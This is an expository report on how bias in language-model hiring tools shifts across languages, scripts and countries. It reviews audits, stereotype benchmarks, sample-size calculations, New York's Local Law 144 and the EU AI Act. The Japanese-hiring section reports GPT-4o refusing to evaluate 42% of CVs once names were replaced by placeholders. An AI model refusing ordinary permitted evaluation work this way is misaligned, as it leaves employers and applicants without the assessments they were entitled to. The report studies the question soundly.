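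The regression results also depend heavily on a few requests. Both models answered most requests with near certainty, whoever was asking. When the text stated backgrounds in Dutch, GPT-4o's average probability of "yes" was between 5% and 95% for only 10 of the 70 requests. Among those ten, the probability was 19.5 points higher for African-Americans than for European-Americans. In English, the gap was 7.6 points, across 18 requests. The two figures cover different sets of requests, so the larger gap in Dutch may come from the choice of requests as well as from the language.

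The results for job offers may have differed from the average. The gaps were largest in finance and in the category that covers dating, adoption and school admission, but Huijzer and Chen do not report the two job offers separately. The names used in the experiment are another weakness. GPT-4o invented four for each combination of gender and background, and the researchers did not survey people about how they understood the names. Eight names per background is also a small sample.

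The models treated the groups almost equally when they summarised the same texts instead of deciding on them. Huijzer and Chen removed demographic words from the summaries and asked the models to decide from what was left. Gender and background made no significant difference in either language. The only significant effect, for 25-year-olds in GPT-3.5's English summaries, may be due to chance, given the many tests. A recruiter who reads a model's summary and decides alone may therefore face less risk than one who asks the model for a verdict. However, these texts were requests of about 120 words, not CVs.

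### Changing the alphabet as well as the language

Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass of Multilingual AI*, used far more names and gave the models far less context. They combined 100 first names and 50 surnames for each of nine ethnic groups to make 45,000 full names. For each name, they asked GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, both released in 2024, to predict the person's score in a mathematics competition and to rate how authentic the person was. The prompts contained no other information about the person.

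They used English prompts with names in Latin letters, and Chinese and Thai prompts with names either in Latin letters or in the script of the prompt. They collected 900,000 responses across the five combinations of language and script, two models and two questions. Because the Chinese and Thai prompts present the same names in two scripts, the design separates the effect of language from the effect of script.

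DeepSeek's ranking of groups by mathematical ability barely changed across conditions, with a rank correlation of at least 0.90 between every pair. Chinese names always came first and Russian names second, while White, Hispanic and Black names always took the last three places. An English audit would have predicted the biased rankings in Chinese and Thai almost perfectly.

GPT-4o-mini's ranking of names changed with the script they were written in. When names were in Latin letters, the rankings were similar across English, Chinese and Thai prompts, with an average correlation of 0.94. Rankings from the Chinese and Thai prompts with names in local script had a correlation of 0.97. Between the Latin and local scripts, the average correlation fell to 0.66. In Thai prompts, GPT-4o-mini ranked Chinese names first for mathematical ability when they were in Latin letters and sixth when they were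 in Thai letters.

Ratings of authenticity were less stable in both models. GPT-4o-mini ranked Thai names last in English prompts and first in Thai prompts when the names were in Thai script. The prompt's language also mattered when the script stayed the same. Indian names came first in English, and White names came first in Chinese, whether the names were in Latin or Chinese characters. The "cultural fit" or "personality" that employers ask a model to judge is closer to authenticity than to mathematical ability, so audit results for these qualities will probably transfer less well.

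The high correlations within the Latin alphabet are moderately reassuring for employers who use Dutch or French. They seem to conflict with the correlation of 0.26 for GPT-4o in Huijzer and Chen's data, but the two experiments differ in precision as well as in task. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo had 5,000 names per group and asked a question that the model could answer only from the name. Huijzer and Chen had eight names per group and found small differences between groups, so chance can easily change how the groups rank.

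Greek and Bulgarian are the only official EU languages that do not use the Latin alphabet, so the drop to 0.66 is most relevant to employers in Greece, Cyprus and Bulgaria. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo tested neither language. Greek and Cyrillic letters are closer to Latin ones than Chinese or Thai characters are, so a model might handle them more like Latin script. But Russian also uses Cyrillic, and both models rated Russian names as mathematically able but inauthentic in every condition. It is unclear whether that association would affect Bulgarian names in Cyrillic.

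Applicants to one employer may also use different alphabets. A Polish engineer who applies to a firm in Sofia could write her name in Latin or Cyrillic letters, while most other applicants would use Cyrillic. If the model is sensitive to script, her choice could change her score. An auditor in Bulgaria or Greece should therefore test each name in both the Latin and the local alphabet, with the rest of the CV in the local language.

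### Gender in Japanese hiring

The preference for women that many English audits found also appears in Japanese. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with prompts entirely in Japanese. The study converted 60 real American CVs in finance and healthcare into the *rirekisho*, the standard Japanese format. Each CV appeared under 12 men's and 12 women's first names, all with the common surname Sato, and the models scored each version from 1 to 10.

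Women scored 0.162 points higher on average. In standard deviations of the difference between paired scores, the effect was:

- 0.38 for GPT-4o
- 0.34 for Claude Sonnet 4.6
- 0.31 for Gemini 2.5 Flash
- 0.15 for DeepSeek-V3
- 0.07 for Llama 3.3 70B, which was not significant

Women also scored 0.141 points higher on fit with Japanese workplace culture. Women hold about 11% of managerial posts in Japan, so the models did not simply reproduce the local labour market.

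The direction of the gender gap therefore transferred, but the study is weaker evidence about its size, because Hoffstedde and colleagues had no English version of the experiment and compared their results with earlier studies that used other CVs and prompts. The ranking of the models by gender gap also differs from the American evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash had no measurable gender gap when Gao and colleagues asked it to accept or reject American applicants, but it clearly favoured women in Japanese. The change from yes-or-no answers to scores could explain this difference as easily as the change of language.

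The test was also only partly Japanese. The CVs described American careers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models under test, had converted them. The prompts gave every name in both Latin letters and Japanese characters, so the experiment could not detect an effect of script like the one in GPT-4o-mini.

Hoffstedde and colleagues also tried two remedies in Japanese. An instruction to ignore names and gender did not significantly reduce the gap. Replacing each name with a placeholder made the male and female versions identical, so it necessarily removed nearly all of the gap. However, GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42% of the CVs with the placeholder. An employer who has tested name removal with one model could therefore find that another model refuses to evaluate many of the CVs.

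### Differences within one language

A model can also treat speakers of the same language differently. In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash to score transcripts of job interviews with 95 people recruited in the UK and Ireland and 99 in India. All the interviews were in English, and the researchers replaced names, cities and other identifying details with placeholders.

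Both models gave the Indian transcripts lower scores for hireability, for the impression the candidate made and for storytelling. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for sentence length, vocabulary, readability and signs of confidence. After this adjustment, British transcripts scored 0.44 points higher for hireability on a five-point scale.

When they put Indian names suggesting different genders, castes or regions into 50 of the transcripts, GPT-4o's scores showed no robust change. A name-swap audit would therefore have missed the lower scores.

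This gap may have causes other than bias. The Indian candidates were all students aged 18 to 23, whereas half of the British group were 30 or older and may have had more experience to talk about. Errors in the automatic transcription of Indian accents may also have lowered the Indian candidates' scores. Rao and colleagues could not separate these influences from a preference for British English.

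The result still matters for audits in Europe, because many minority applicants write in a second language or a regional variety. An auditor who translates one CV and changes the name gives every group the same fluent text. To learn how the model treats real applicants, the auditor would also have to vary how the text is written while holding qualifications fixed.

### What multilingual bias benchmarks add

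Researchers have tested more European languages with stereotype benchmarks than with hiring audits. The benchmarks use questions or sentence pairs to test whether a model links a group with a trait, which is different from testing how it judges job applicants.

The broadest European benchmark, *EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues, 2025), supports the view that findings about gender bias transfer across languages. It tested 24 models in 30 European languages, including Greek and Bulgarian, and measured whether they gave a sentence such as "I am emotional" a higher probability with a female or a male speaker. In every language, the models most strongly linked women with being beautiful, empathetic and neat, and men with being leaders, strong, tough and professional. There were local exceptions, such as in Czech, where three European models linked childishness more with women, although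 the benchmark treats it as a stereotype about men.

The researchers machine-translated the sentences from one English list, so the benchmark is better at finding shared stereotypes than local ones. Even a stereotype that is the same in two languages may not show which way a hiring gap will go in either of them. Llama-3.1-8B was one of the models that linked men with leadership and professionalism, but in Gao and colleagues' American audit it called back women slightly more often than men.

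*MBBQ* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2024) tested seven models from 2023 and 2024 with matched questions in English, Dutch, Spanish and Turkish. A typical question describes two people and asks which of them is bad with technology, without giving enough information to answer. A control version with ordinary first names tested whether a model understood each language equally well. All but the most accurate model showed significantly different levels of bias across languages. The models were generally most biased in Spanish and least biased in English or Turkish.

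To make the questions comparable, Neplenbroek and colleagues used only stereotypes that native speakers recognised in all four languages. They left out race, religion and nationality because stereotypes about them vary so much between countries. The cleanest multilingual comparison therefore does not cover the characteristics that matter most in European tests of ethnic discrimination.

Strazda and Spanakis (2025) took the opposite approach in *Dutch CrowS-Pairs* and adapted 1,463 American sentence pairs to the Netherlands, for example by replacing "Mexican" with "Moroccan" where appropriate. English models chose the more stereotyped sentence in 61% to 65% of pairs, French models in 55% to 58% and two Dutch models in 55%. But these were different models, mostly small ones from before the era of chatbots, so the figures do not show how one model's behaviour changes with the language.

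In *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses*, Forcada Rodríguez, Perez-de-Viñaspre and colleagues (2025) asked Llama models to suggest jobs for a friend who had just been laid off. They wrote the prompts in English, Spanish and German, and varied the friend's pronouns and country of origin. They counted any departure from suggesting jobs equally to every group as bias. The prompt language strongly affected the suggestions, and Spanish prompts produced the least bias.

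Sun (2026), in *From Language to Country to Valence*, collected 12,000 Reddit posts written locally in English, Spanish, French and German, and had six models choose which group belonged in each post. The score measures how consistent a model's choices are over ten tries, whether or not they match the stereotype. It averaged 0.250 in English, 0.284 in French, 0.315 in Spanish and 0.319 in German. Random choices would score about 0.246.

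In Sun's data, posts from Australian forums scored 0.059 higher than posts in the same language from Canadian forums, a larger difference than the 0.034 between English and French. The posts differed in topic and wording, so neither difference isolates the effect of country or language.

The language with the most bias varies across the benchmarks. The table includes Kumar (2026), whose experiment is described below.

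| Benchmark | Languages | Most bias | Least bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neplenbroek and colleagues | English, Dutch, Spanish, Turkish | Spanish | English or Turkish |
| Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues | English, Spanish, German | – | Spanish |
| Sun | English, Spanish, French, German | German | English |
| Strazda and Spanakis | English, French, Dutch | English | Dutch |
| Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation* | English and seven others | English | Swahili |

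An employer can't assume that any European language is generally safer or riskier than English, because the results depend on the models tested and on what the benchmark counts as bias.

A model may have similar average scores in two languages but respond differently to individual items. Kumar tested ten openly available models on 362 English items and their translations. Each item offers a stereotyped and a counter-stereotyped continuation, and the score is based on which one the model assigns the higher probability. Kumar also reworded the items in English to measure how much scores change because of wording alone.

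The average score was almost the same in Spanish (0.528) and English (0.536), with 0.5 meaning no preference. But the models made the same choice in English and Spanish on only 63% of items, and in English and French on 62%. When items were reworded within English, the models made the same choice on 70%. Across all seven translations, an item's English score had a correlation of 0.23 with its translated score, compared with 0.48 with its score after rewording.

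Poor translation does not explain most of this difference. Among translations that a separate model judged fully faithful, the correlation rose only to 0.27. Scores were also stable within Spanish, where reworded items correlated at 0.82 with the originals. In a hiring audit, the equivalent would be a model that has the same gap in two languages but disadvantages different people. An auditor can check for this by comparing results for each CV as well as the averages.

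### Why a result might change with the language

Models learn from different texts in each language, and those texts may describe the same groups differently. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* found that seven models linked words from this street language with names common among people with a migration background, and words from standard Dutch with native Dutch names. GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet showed some of the strongest links. An audit in English would not test this association.

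*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) looked for internal features that respond differently to stereotyped and other answers in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. It then switched off individual features and measured the effect in English, Spanish and Dutch. Only 6% to 18% of the features had consistent effects across languages, which suggests that a correction built on English examples might miss much of the bias in Dutch. However, the test covered stereotypes such as those about age and gender, and the proportion depends on the paper's criterion for consistency.

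Separate training texts can't be the whole explanation, because some biases barely change between languages. DeepSeek ranked groups by mathematical ability in nearly the same order in three languages, and the strongest gender stereotypes were the same across 30 languages. A model may share some associations across languages and learn others separately in each.

A different explanation is post-training. If developers mainly correct bias against groups that matter in American debates, the correction should affect African-Americans and women in every language but have little effect on Turkish or Moroccan applicants. Much of the evidence fits this explanation. Huijzer and Chen found that the models they tested favoured African-Americans and women in both languages, and suggest that developers may have overcorrected. The preference for women in Japanese is also consistent with this explanation.

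The explanation fits the details less well. GPT-4o's preference for African-Americans was stronger in Dutch than in English when the text stated their background (0.407 against 0.327), but much weaker when only a name suggested it (0.051 against 0.157). GPT-4o also favoured Moroccan over European-American applicants in every condition, so the preference was not confined to American minorities. Post-training also has no uniform effect on bias. Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues found less bias in Llama models trained to follow instructions, but Rowe and colleagues found that this training sometimes strengthened gender stereotypes.

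A model might also favour names that match the language of the text, as Lippens suggested after his Dutch audit. If so, Dutch names should do better relative to American ones when the prompt changes from English to Dutch.

In Huijzer and Chen's data with names only, switching to Dutch lowered the coefficient for Dutch names relative to European-American ones, from −0.073 to −0.084 for GPT-3.5 and from +0.134 to −0.118 for GPT-4o. Measured in percentage points, however, Dutch names gained 0.8 with GPT-3.5 and lost 2.6 with GPT-4o. In Dutch, GPT-3.5 also preferred European-American names to Dutch ones, the reverse of what Lippens found with Flemish vacancies. A preference for local applicants could explain Lippens's result, and such a preference would matter less for a parole hearing or a patent.

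There is better evidence that matching the script to the name has an effect. In Thai prompts, DeepSeek ranked Thai names first for authenticity when they were in Thai letters and fifth when they were in Latin letters. But GPT-4o-mini still ranked Thai names last for mathematical ability when both the prompt and the names were in Thai. A matching script may make a person seem more authentic without making them seem more able.

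To separate these explanations, researchers could test the same model with Dutch, Turkish and African-American names in English and Dutch, before and after post-training. A difference between languages that exists before post-training would point to the original training text. One that appears only afterwards, and mainly for African-American names, would point to the correction of American biases. If Dutch names do better in Dutch and African-American names do better in English at both stages, the match between name and language is the better explanation.

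### How large a test has to be

A small test will usually show no significant difference between English and Dutch, whether or not a real one exists. An auditor who relies on such a test may therefore wrongly conclude that the English result transfers.

Suppose a model judges pairs of CVs that differ only in the name, and gives the two CVs in a pair different answers 5% of the time. Each pair adds 1 to the count if only the majority applicant succeeds, subtracts 1 if only the minority applicant does, and adds 0 otherwise. The average over all pairs is the callback gap. When the gap is small, the variance of each pair's contribution is about 0.05. Comparing the gaps in two languages doubles the variance, so the number of pairs needed in each language is

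n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.05 ÷ (difference to detect)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a difference of 1 percentage point, or 0.01, requires 7,840 pairs per language. Each pair needs two judgements, so a test of two languages requires 31,360 judgements.

The 5% assumption is realistic for some models and optimistic for others. If the pairs were independent, the margins of error in Gao and colleagues' American audit imply that GPT-4o-mini treated the two applicants differently in about 4% of pairs and Llama-3.1-8B in about 15%.

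| Difference between the two gaps | Pairs per language if 5% differ | Pairs per language if 15% differ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,840 | 23,520 |
| 2 points | 1,960 | 5,880 |
| 5 points | 314 | 941 |

Using the same CVs in both languages can reduce these numbers if the model tends to treat the same pairs unequally in each. Reusing a few CVs with thousands of names increases them, because the results for one CV are not independent. Huijzer and Chen ran thousands of prompts, but they all came from 70 requests.

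Kumar checked the sensitivity of the stereotype test by adding artificial differences to data that had none. With about 360 items per language, the test detected a difference of 0.06 in 94% of runs but a difference of 0.02 in only 19%. Detecting the smaller difference reliably would take about 850 items. When Kumar deliberately mixed up the labels for stereotyped and counter-stereotyped answers, all the reliable differences between languages disappeared, which shows that a simple labelling mistake can produce a false result of no difference.

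An auditor who wants to show that a result transfers should decide beforehand how large a difference between languages would matter, then check whether the confidence interval rules it out. If 5% of pairs differ, the 95% interval extends about 0.7 points either side of the estimated difference between languages with 7,840 pairs per language, and 2.8 points with 500. When a tool selects one applicant in ten, a 2-point gap reaches the four-fifths threshold, so an auditor using 500 pairs could measure identical gaps in English and Dutch and still not rule out a difference large enough to turn a pass into a fail.

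## What official audits cover and what records of real use show

Two laws deal directly with bias in hiring tools, and neither explicitly requires testing in more than one language. New York City's Local Law 144 makes employers publish bias audits that use American racial categories. The European Union's AI Act will make companies that develop hiring tools, or sell them under their own name, examine their data for bias and take account of where the tool will be used.

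| | Local Law 144 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start | July 2023 | 2 December 2027 |
| Who does the assessment | An independent auditor | The provider |
| Groups | Sex, plus American race and ethnicity categories | Groups covered by EU discrimination law |
| Measure | Ratio of selection rates | The provider's choice |
| Place of use | No requirement | Data must take account of the setting |
| Pass mark | None | None in the articles on risk and data |

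### Local Law 144 in New York

New York City law forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023) limits this requirement to tools whose output the employer relies on alone, weights above every other criterion or uses to overrule other conclusions. The law therefore does not apply to an employer who treats a model's score as one of several equal factors.

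For each group, the auditor calculates an "impact ratio", which is the discrimination ratio with the most selected group as the reference. The auditor does this by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women, but not by religion.

If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Employers can invite a very different share of applicants, and this changes the ratio of the minority's pass rate to the majority's. If minority applicants' odds of passing the cutoff are 0.7 times the majority's, the ratio is 0.82 when half of the majority passes and 0.72 when a tenth does.

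A further problem is that language models give many applicants the same score. In Lippens's Dutch audit, so many applications got the median score of 70 that at most about 28% scored above it, rather than about half.

Auditors must normally use records of real applicants, which may come from several employers. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The published ratio may therefore come mostly from applicants to other firms, and the rule does not require separate results by job, country or language.

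The audits also have no pass mark. In one of the department's examples, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit", and the impact ratio is 0.58 for White applicants and 0.65 for Asian applicants. The employer would satisfy the audit requirement by publishing these results, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500 list of the largest American companies. They report that an earlier search, described in *Null Compliance* (2024), found only 13 reports. A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool.

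In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios concerned race, either alone or combined with sex. Readers often can't tell what such a ratio describes because 62% of the audits did not identify the job. Several employers' reports on HireVue's tools also appeared to repeat the same underlying results.

The law allows auditors to use test data when there are too few real records. Gerchick and colleagues found that 16% of the reports used test data. One auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, and another had used data in which every group had the same selection rate, so an employer could not learn from either audit how the tool treats people.

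Missing information about applicants is a more common weakness. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was unknown for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing applicants could change a group's result:

Lowest possible selection rate = selected ÷ (applicants + unknown)

Highest possible selection rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

The department's other worked example shows how wide this range can be. The tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants, which gives an impact ratio of 0.84. The example also includes 250 people of unknown sex or race. If all 250 were Black, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27, depending on how many of them the tool selected.

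Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. Under it, 70% of the published ratios they could check might really be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure would be 28%.

According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the New York State Comptroller concluded in December 2025 that the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law was "ineffective", citing its handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. A Belgian employer whose supplier offers a New York audit as proof of fairness would therefore need to ask which jobs, countries and applicants the audit covers.

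### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act classes tools that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. It makes exceptions, such as for tools that perform only a narrow procedural task, but not for tools that profile people. Scoring CVs with a model probably counts as profiling, because the model evaluates individuals from their personal data.

Article 10, which contains the main rules on data, requires providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination under EU law, and to take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be sufficiently representative, including of the people on whom the tool will be used. Under Article 10(4), data sets must also reflect the particular features of the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of use, as far as the tool's purpose requires. This wording comes from the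 law firm Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Article 10(4) doesn't mention language, but language is arguably part of the geographical or contextual setting, since a tool for Flemish employers will read mostly Dutch CVs. On this reading, a provider that had tested its tool only on English CVs would have trouble showing that its data fit Flanders. The provider could reply that the tool's purpose, matching skills to vacancies, does not require separate data for each language. The evidence that GPT-4o's ranking of groups changed between English and Dutch weakens that reply, though the differences were small and those tests contained few hiring decisions.

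Under Article 42, a tool is presumed to meet Article 10(4) if its provider has trained and tested it on data that reflect the setting where it will be used. A Dutch test alone would not be enough, because the training data must also reflect that setting. A vendor that builds its product on a general language model may struggle to show what data the model was trained on. The amended Act requires the vendor and the model's supplier to agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will provide.

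Providers must test high-risk tools against measures and thresholds they set in advance. Neither Article 9, on risk management, nor Article 10 sets a figure such as four-fifths or requires separate tests for each country. Providers of hiring tools also assess their own compliance, without an outside body. One provider could therefore test Dutch CVs with Turkish and Moroccan names while another used a single pooled test for the whole EU, and both could declare that they comply.

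European standards could narrow this choice, for example by requiring separate results for each language. If the EU publishes a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, providers that follow the standard are presumed to meet the requirements it covers. But the standards were late, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, gives this delay as one reason for moving the start of the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments are in force.

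If a provider lawfully puts a type of tool on the market before the deadline, it can keep selling that type even after the deadline without meeting the new requirements, until it changes the design significantly. The provider must then assess compliance, as it must after any substantial modification of a tool that has already passed an assessment. Replacing the underlying language model could well count as such a change. For bias, it should, because results differed so much between models in the American audits.

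### Why European employers often cannot calculate the ratios

An auditor can compare selection rates by origin only if someone has recorded the applicants' origin. EU data protection law treats racial or ethnic origin as a special category of personal data, which organisations may process only in limited circumstances. In France, where the state bars most official measurement of ethnicity, employers are especially unlikely to have such records. Sex is not a special category, so comparing women and men is usually easier.

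If an employer doesn't know any applicant's origin, Gerchick and colleagues' method gives a range too wide to be useful. Paired audits, which change the names on fictitious CVs, avoid this problem because the auditor assigns each applicant to a group. They can therefore be run in countries where the New York method cannot.

An employer could instead guess real applicants' origins from their names, but this might create sensitive data, and wrong guesses would make the comparison less accurate. In Dasanaike's test on Florida voters, for instance, GPT-4.1-mini correctly classified fewer than half of the Black voters.

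The AI Act contains an exception that allows providers to use sensitive data to find and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus moved it to a new Article 4a and extended it to employers that use high-risk tools, as well as to providers and users of other AI systems. It applies before the high-risk duties begin, so that providers can prepare. Among its conditions are:

- The use of sensitive data must be strictly necessary.
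- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Nobody outside the organisation may receive or access the data.
- The organisation must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

The fictitious CVs used in name-swapping audits are synthetic data, so under the second condition an employer that wants to use applicants' real ethnic origin must explain why such a paired audit would not be effective. One good reason is that a name swap would miss bias that comes from the rest of a real CV. The employer could support this argument by running the paired audit first and showing which risks it leaves untested.

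The third condition may make independent research harder, since a university could not simply receive a file of applicants' ethnic origins under this exception. Deleting the data also makes it harder to repeat an analysis when the model changes. These limits protect applicants from misuse of their data. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities recommended that any processing under the exception remain strictly necessary and clearly limited in scope, National Law Review reports.

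Article 4a does not oblige employers to look for bias. Those who do look would still have to ask applicants for any information they had not collected, and some applicants will decline to answer. If people who expect discrimination decline more often, the ratio among those who answer could be misleading.

### Gaps that pooled results concealed

The best evidence from a tool in use comes from pymetrics, an American company whose software assesses applicants through online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could not edit or veto the research.

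Applicants play 12 or 16 games that measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and planning. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The model then scores each applicant between 0 and 1, and anyone above 0.5 gets a recommendation. Bommasani and colleagues treat the lack of a recommendation as a rejection, because positions attracted 2,404 applications on average and employers could not review them all by hand.

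Researchers at pymetrics had pooled the results and found no ratio below four-fifths. Bommasani and colleagues found the same when they pooled the data, but they found some ratios below four-fifths when they tested each position separately. They counted a position as having an adverse impact only if its ratio was below four-fifths and the difference was statistically significant after a correction for testing many positions. The pooled ratios in the table are calculated from the published selection rates.

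| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled ratio | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% | – |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% | – |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% | 25.9% |

The last column shows the share of each group's applications that went to positions with an adverse impact on that group. For Black applicants, this is much higher than the share of positions with an adverse impact, because some of these positions attracted many applications. If the models at these positions had recommended every group at the rate of the most selected group, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people.

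Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, explains the discrepancy with an example. If a tool often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, the two patterns can cancel out in the average. Even grouping similar jobs hid most of the problem. Among computing and mathematical jobs, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, but one position in six had an adverse impact on them. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group in which the combined figures for Black and Asian applicants fell below 0.8.

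The study also casts doubt on tests that a vendor runs before releasing a tool. The company tries to remove bias from every model, and outside researchers it funded found that the seven models they inspected were constrained during training to avoid adverse impact. Once real people applied, the company's models still had an adverse impact on Black applicants in about a tenth of the positions. A likely reason is that the real applicants differed from the people in the test data. If so, the test results did not fully transfer to the employer's applicants, even though the model and the language stayed the same.

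The findings are limited evidence about language models, because the tool scored games and read no CVs, and the records end before employers began to use chatbots widely. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs, so they can't say whether a fairer model would have served employers equally well. About 60% of applicants didn't give their race. The researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 people gave theirs, and therefore expect that they undercounted the problem.

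They also found that the same people tended to fail repeatedly. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, more than independent decisions would produce. By contrast, in data from Kline and colleagues' field experiment with large American employers, the share of applicants ignored by every employer was what one would expect from independent decisions. Applying more widely helped. When the researchers ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 of the models, every model rejected some of them, but none was rejected by all the models. Still, because rejections tend to repeat, an applicant who moves to another country may have less of a fresh start if employers there use the same vendor.

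### What pooling across countries could hide

The same cancelling out can happen between countries. Suppose a vendor combines one tool's results from France and the Netherlands. The figures in this example are invented.

| | France | Netherlands | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Majority selected | 500 (50%) | 500 (50%) | 1,000 (50%) |
| Minority applicants | 200 | 300 | 500 |
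| Minority selected | 70 (35%) | 156 (52%) | 226 (45%) |
| Discrimination ratio | 0.70 | 1.04 | 0.90 |

The pooled result would mislead a French employer, because it passes comfortably even though minority applicants in France are 30% less likely to succeed than majority applicants.

Pooling can also create a disparity where none exists. Suppose the tool selects 60% of applicants from each group in one country and 20% from each group in another. If 80% of majority applicants apply in the first country and 80% of minority applicants apply in the second, the pooled selection rates are 52% for the majority and 28% for the minority, a ratio of 0.54. The vendor might then try to correct a bias that the tool doesn't have.

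The way audits group applicants can also hide bias. The pymetrics applicants came from many countries, and London was the most common city in the data, but everyone chose from American racial categories or "Other". A penalty for people of Turkish or Moroccan descent could therefore go undetected even in one country's results. New York's rule lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. A vendor that applied this threshold to pooled European records could exclude Surinamese applicants, who are numerous in the Netherlands but rare in most of the EU.

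Vendors have one good reason to pool, which is that small samples give unreliable answers. The number of applicants needed from each group to detect a difference between two selection rates, p and q, is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p × (1 − p) + q × (1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

With selection rates of 50% and 40%, a ratio of 0.8, an auditor needs about 384 applicants per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With rates of 20% and 16%, the ratio is the same, but the auditor needs about 1,440 per group. The pymetrics positions averaged only about 90 applications each from people who identified themselves as Black. A vendor could publish each country's results next to the pooled figure, with margins of error, so that employers can see which national results are too uncertain to use.

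### Different scores for identical CVs

A single commercial tool can also give inconsistent results. Privacy International, a campaign group, tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February 2026 for *Humanless Resources*, published that July. Talenteria uses OpenAI's technology for some tasks, including initial screening, though it is unclear how much of its scoring depends on that technology.

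The group created ten identical adverts for a technologist and ten candidates with the same CV, and sent one candidate to each advert. It then sent all ten candidates to a single advert, and repeated both steps for a legal officer. Both platforms gave identical CVs different scores. On Talenteria, the scores differed enough that one candidate could get an interview and another a rejection.

Both platforms also favoured generic CVs that ChatGPT had written from the job description, even though these left out the names of employers and universities. Applicants who write in a second language might gain if they let a chatbot rewrite their CV and lose out if they don't, an effect that a name-swap audit would miss.

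These repeated tests compared identical applications, so they measure reliability, not whether either platform disadvantages a group. Bommasani and colleagues break down their main results by position and occupation. Neither study can therefore show whether a tool treats Moroccan applicants the same way in Antwerp and Lyon. That would take records from both cities for the same tool and similar jobs, with applicants' origin recorded in the same way.

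Inconsistent scores make paired audits harder to interpret too. Suppose a tool's score for the same CV varies with a standard deviation of 5 points. If an auditor scores one CV once under a Dutch name and once under a Turkish name, chance alone gives the difference a standard deviation of about 7 points. An auditor who runs each CV once in English and once in Dutch could easily mistake this random variation for an effect of language. Scoring each version ten times and comparing the averages reduces the standard deviation of the difference to about 2.2 points.
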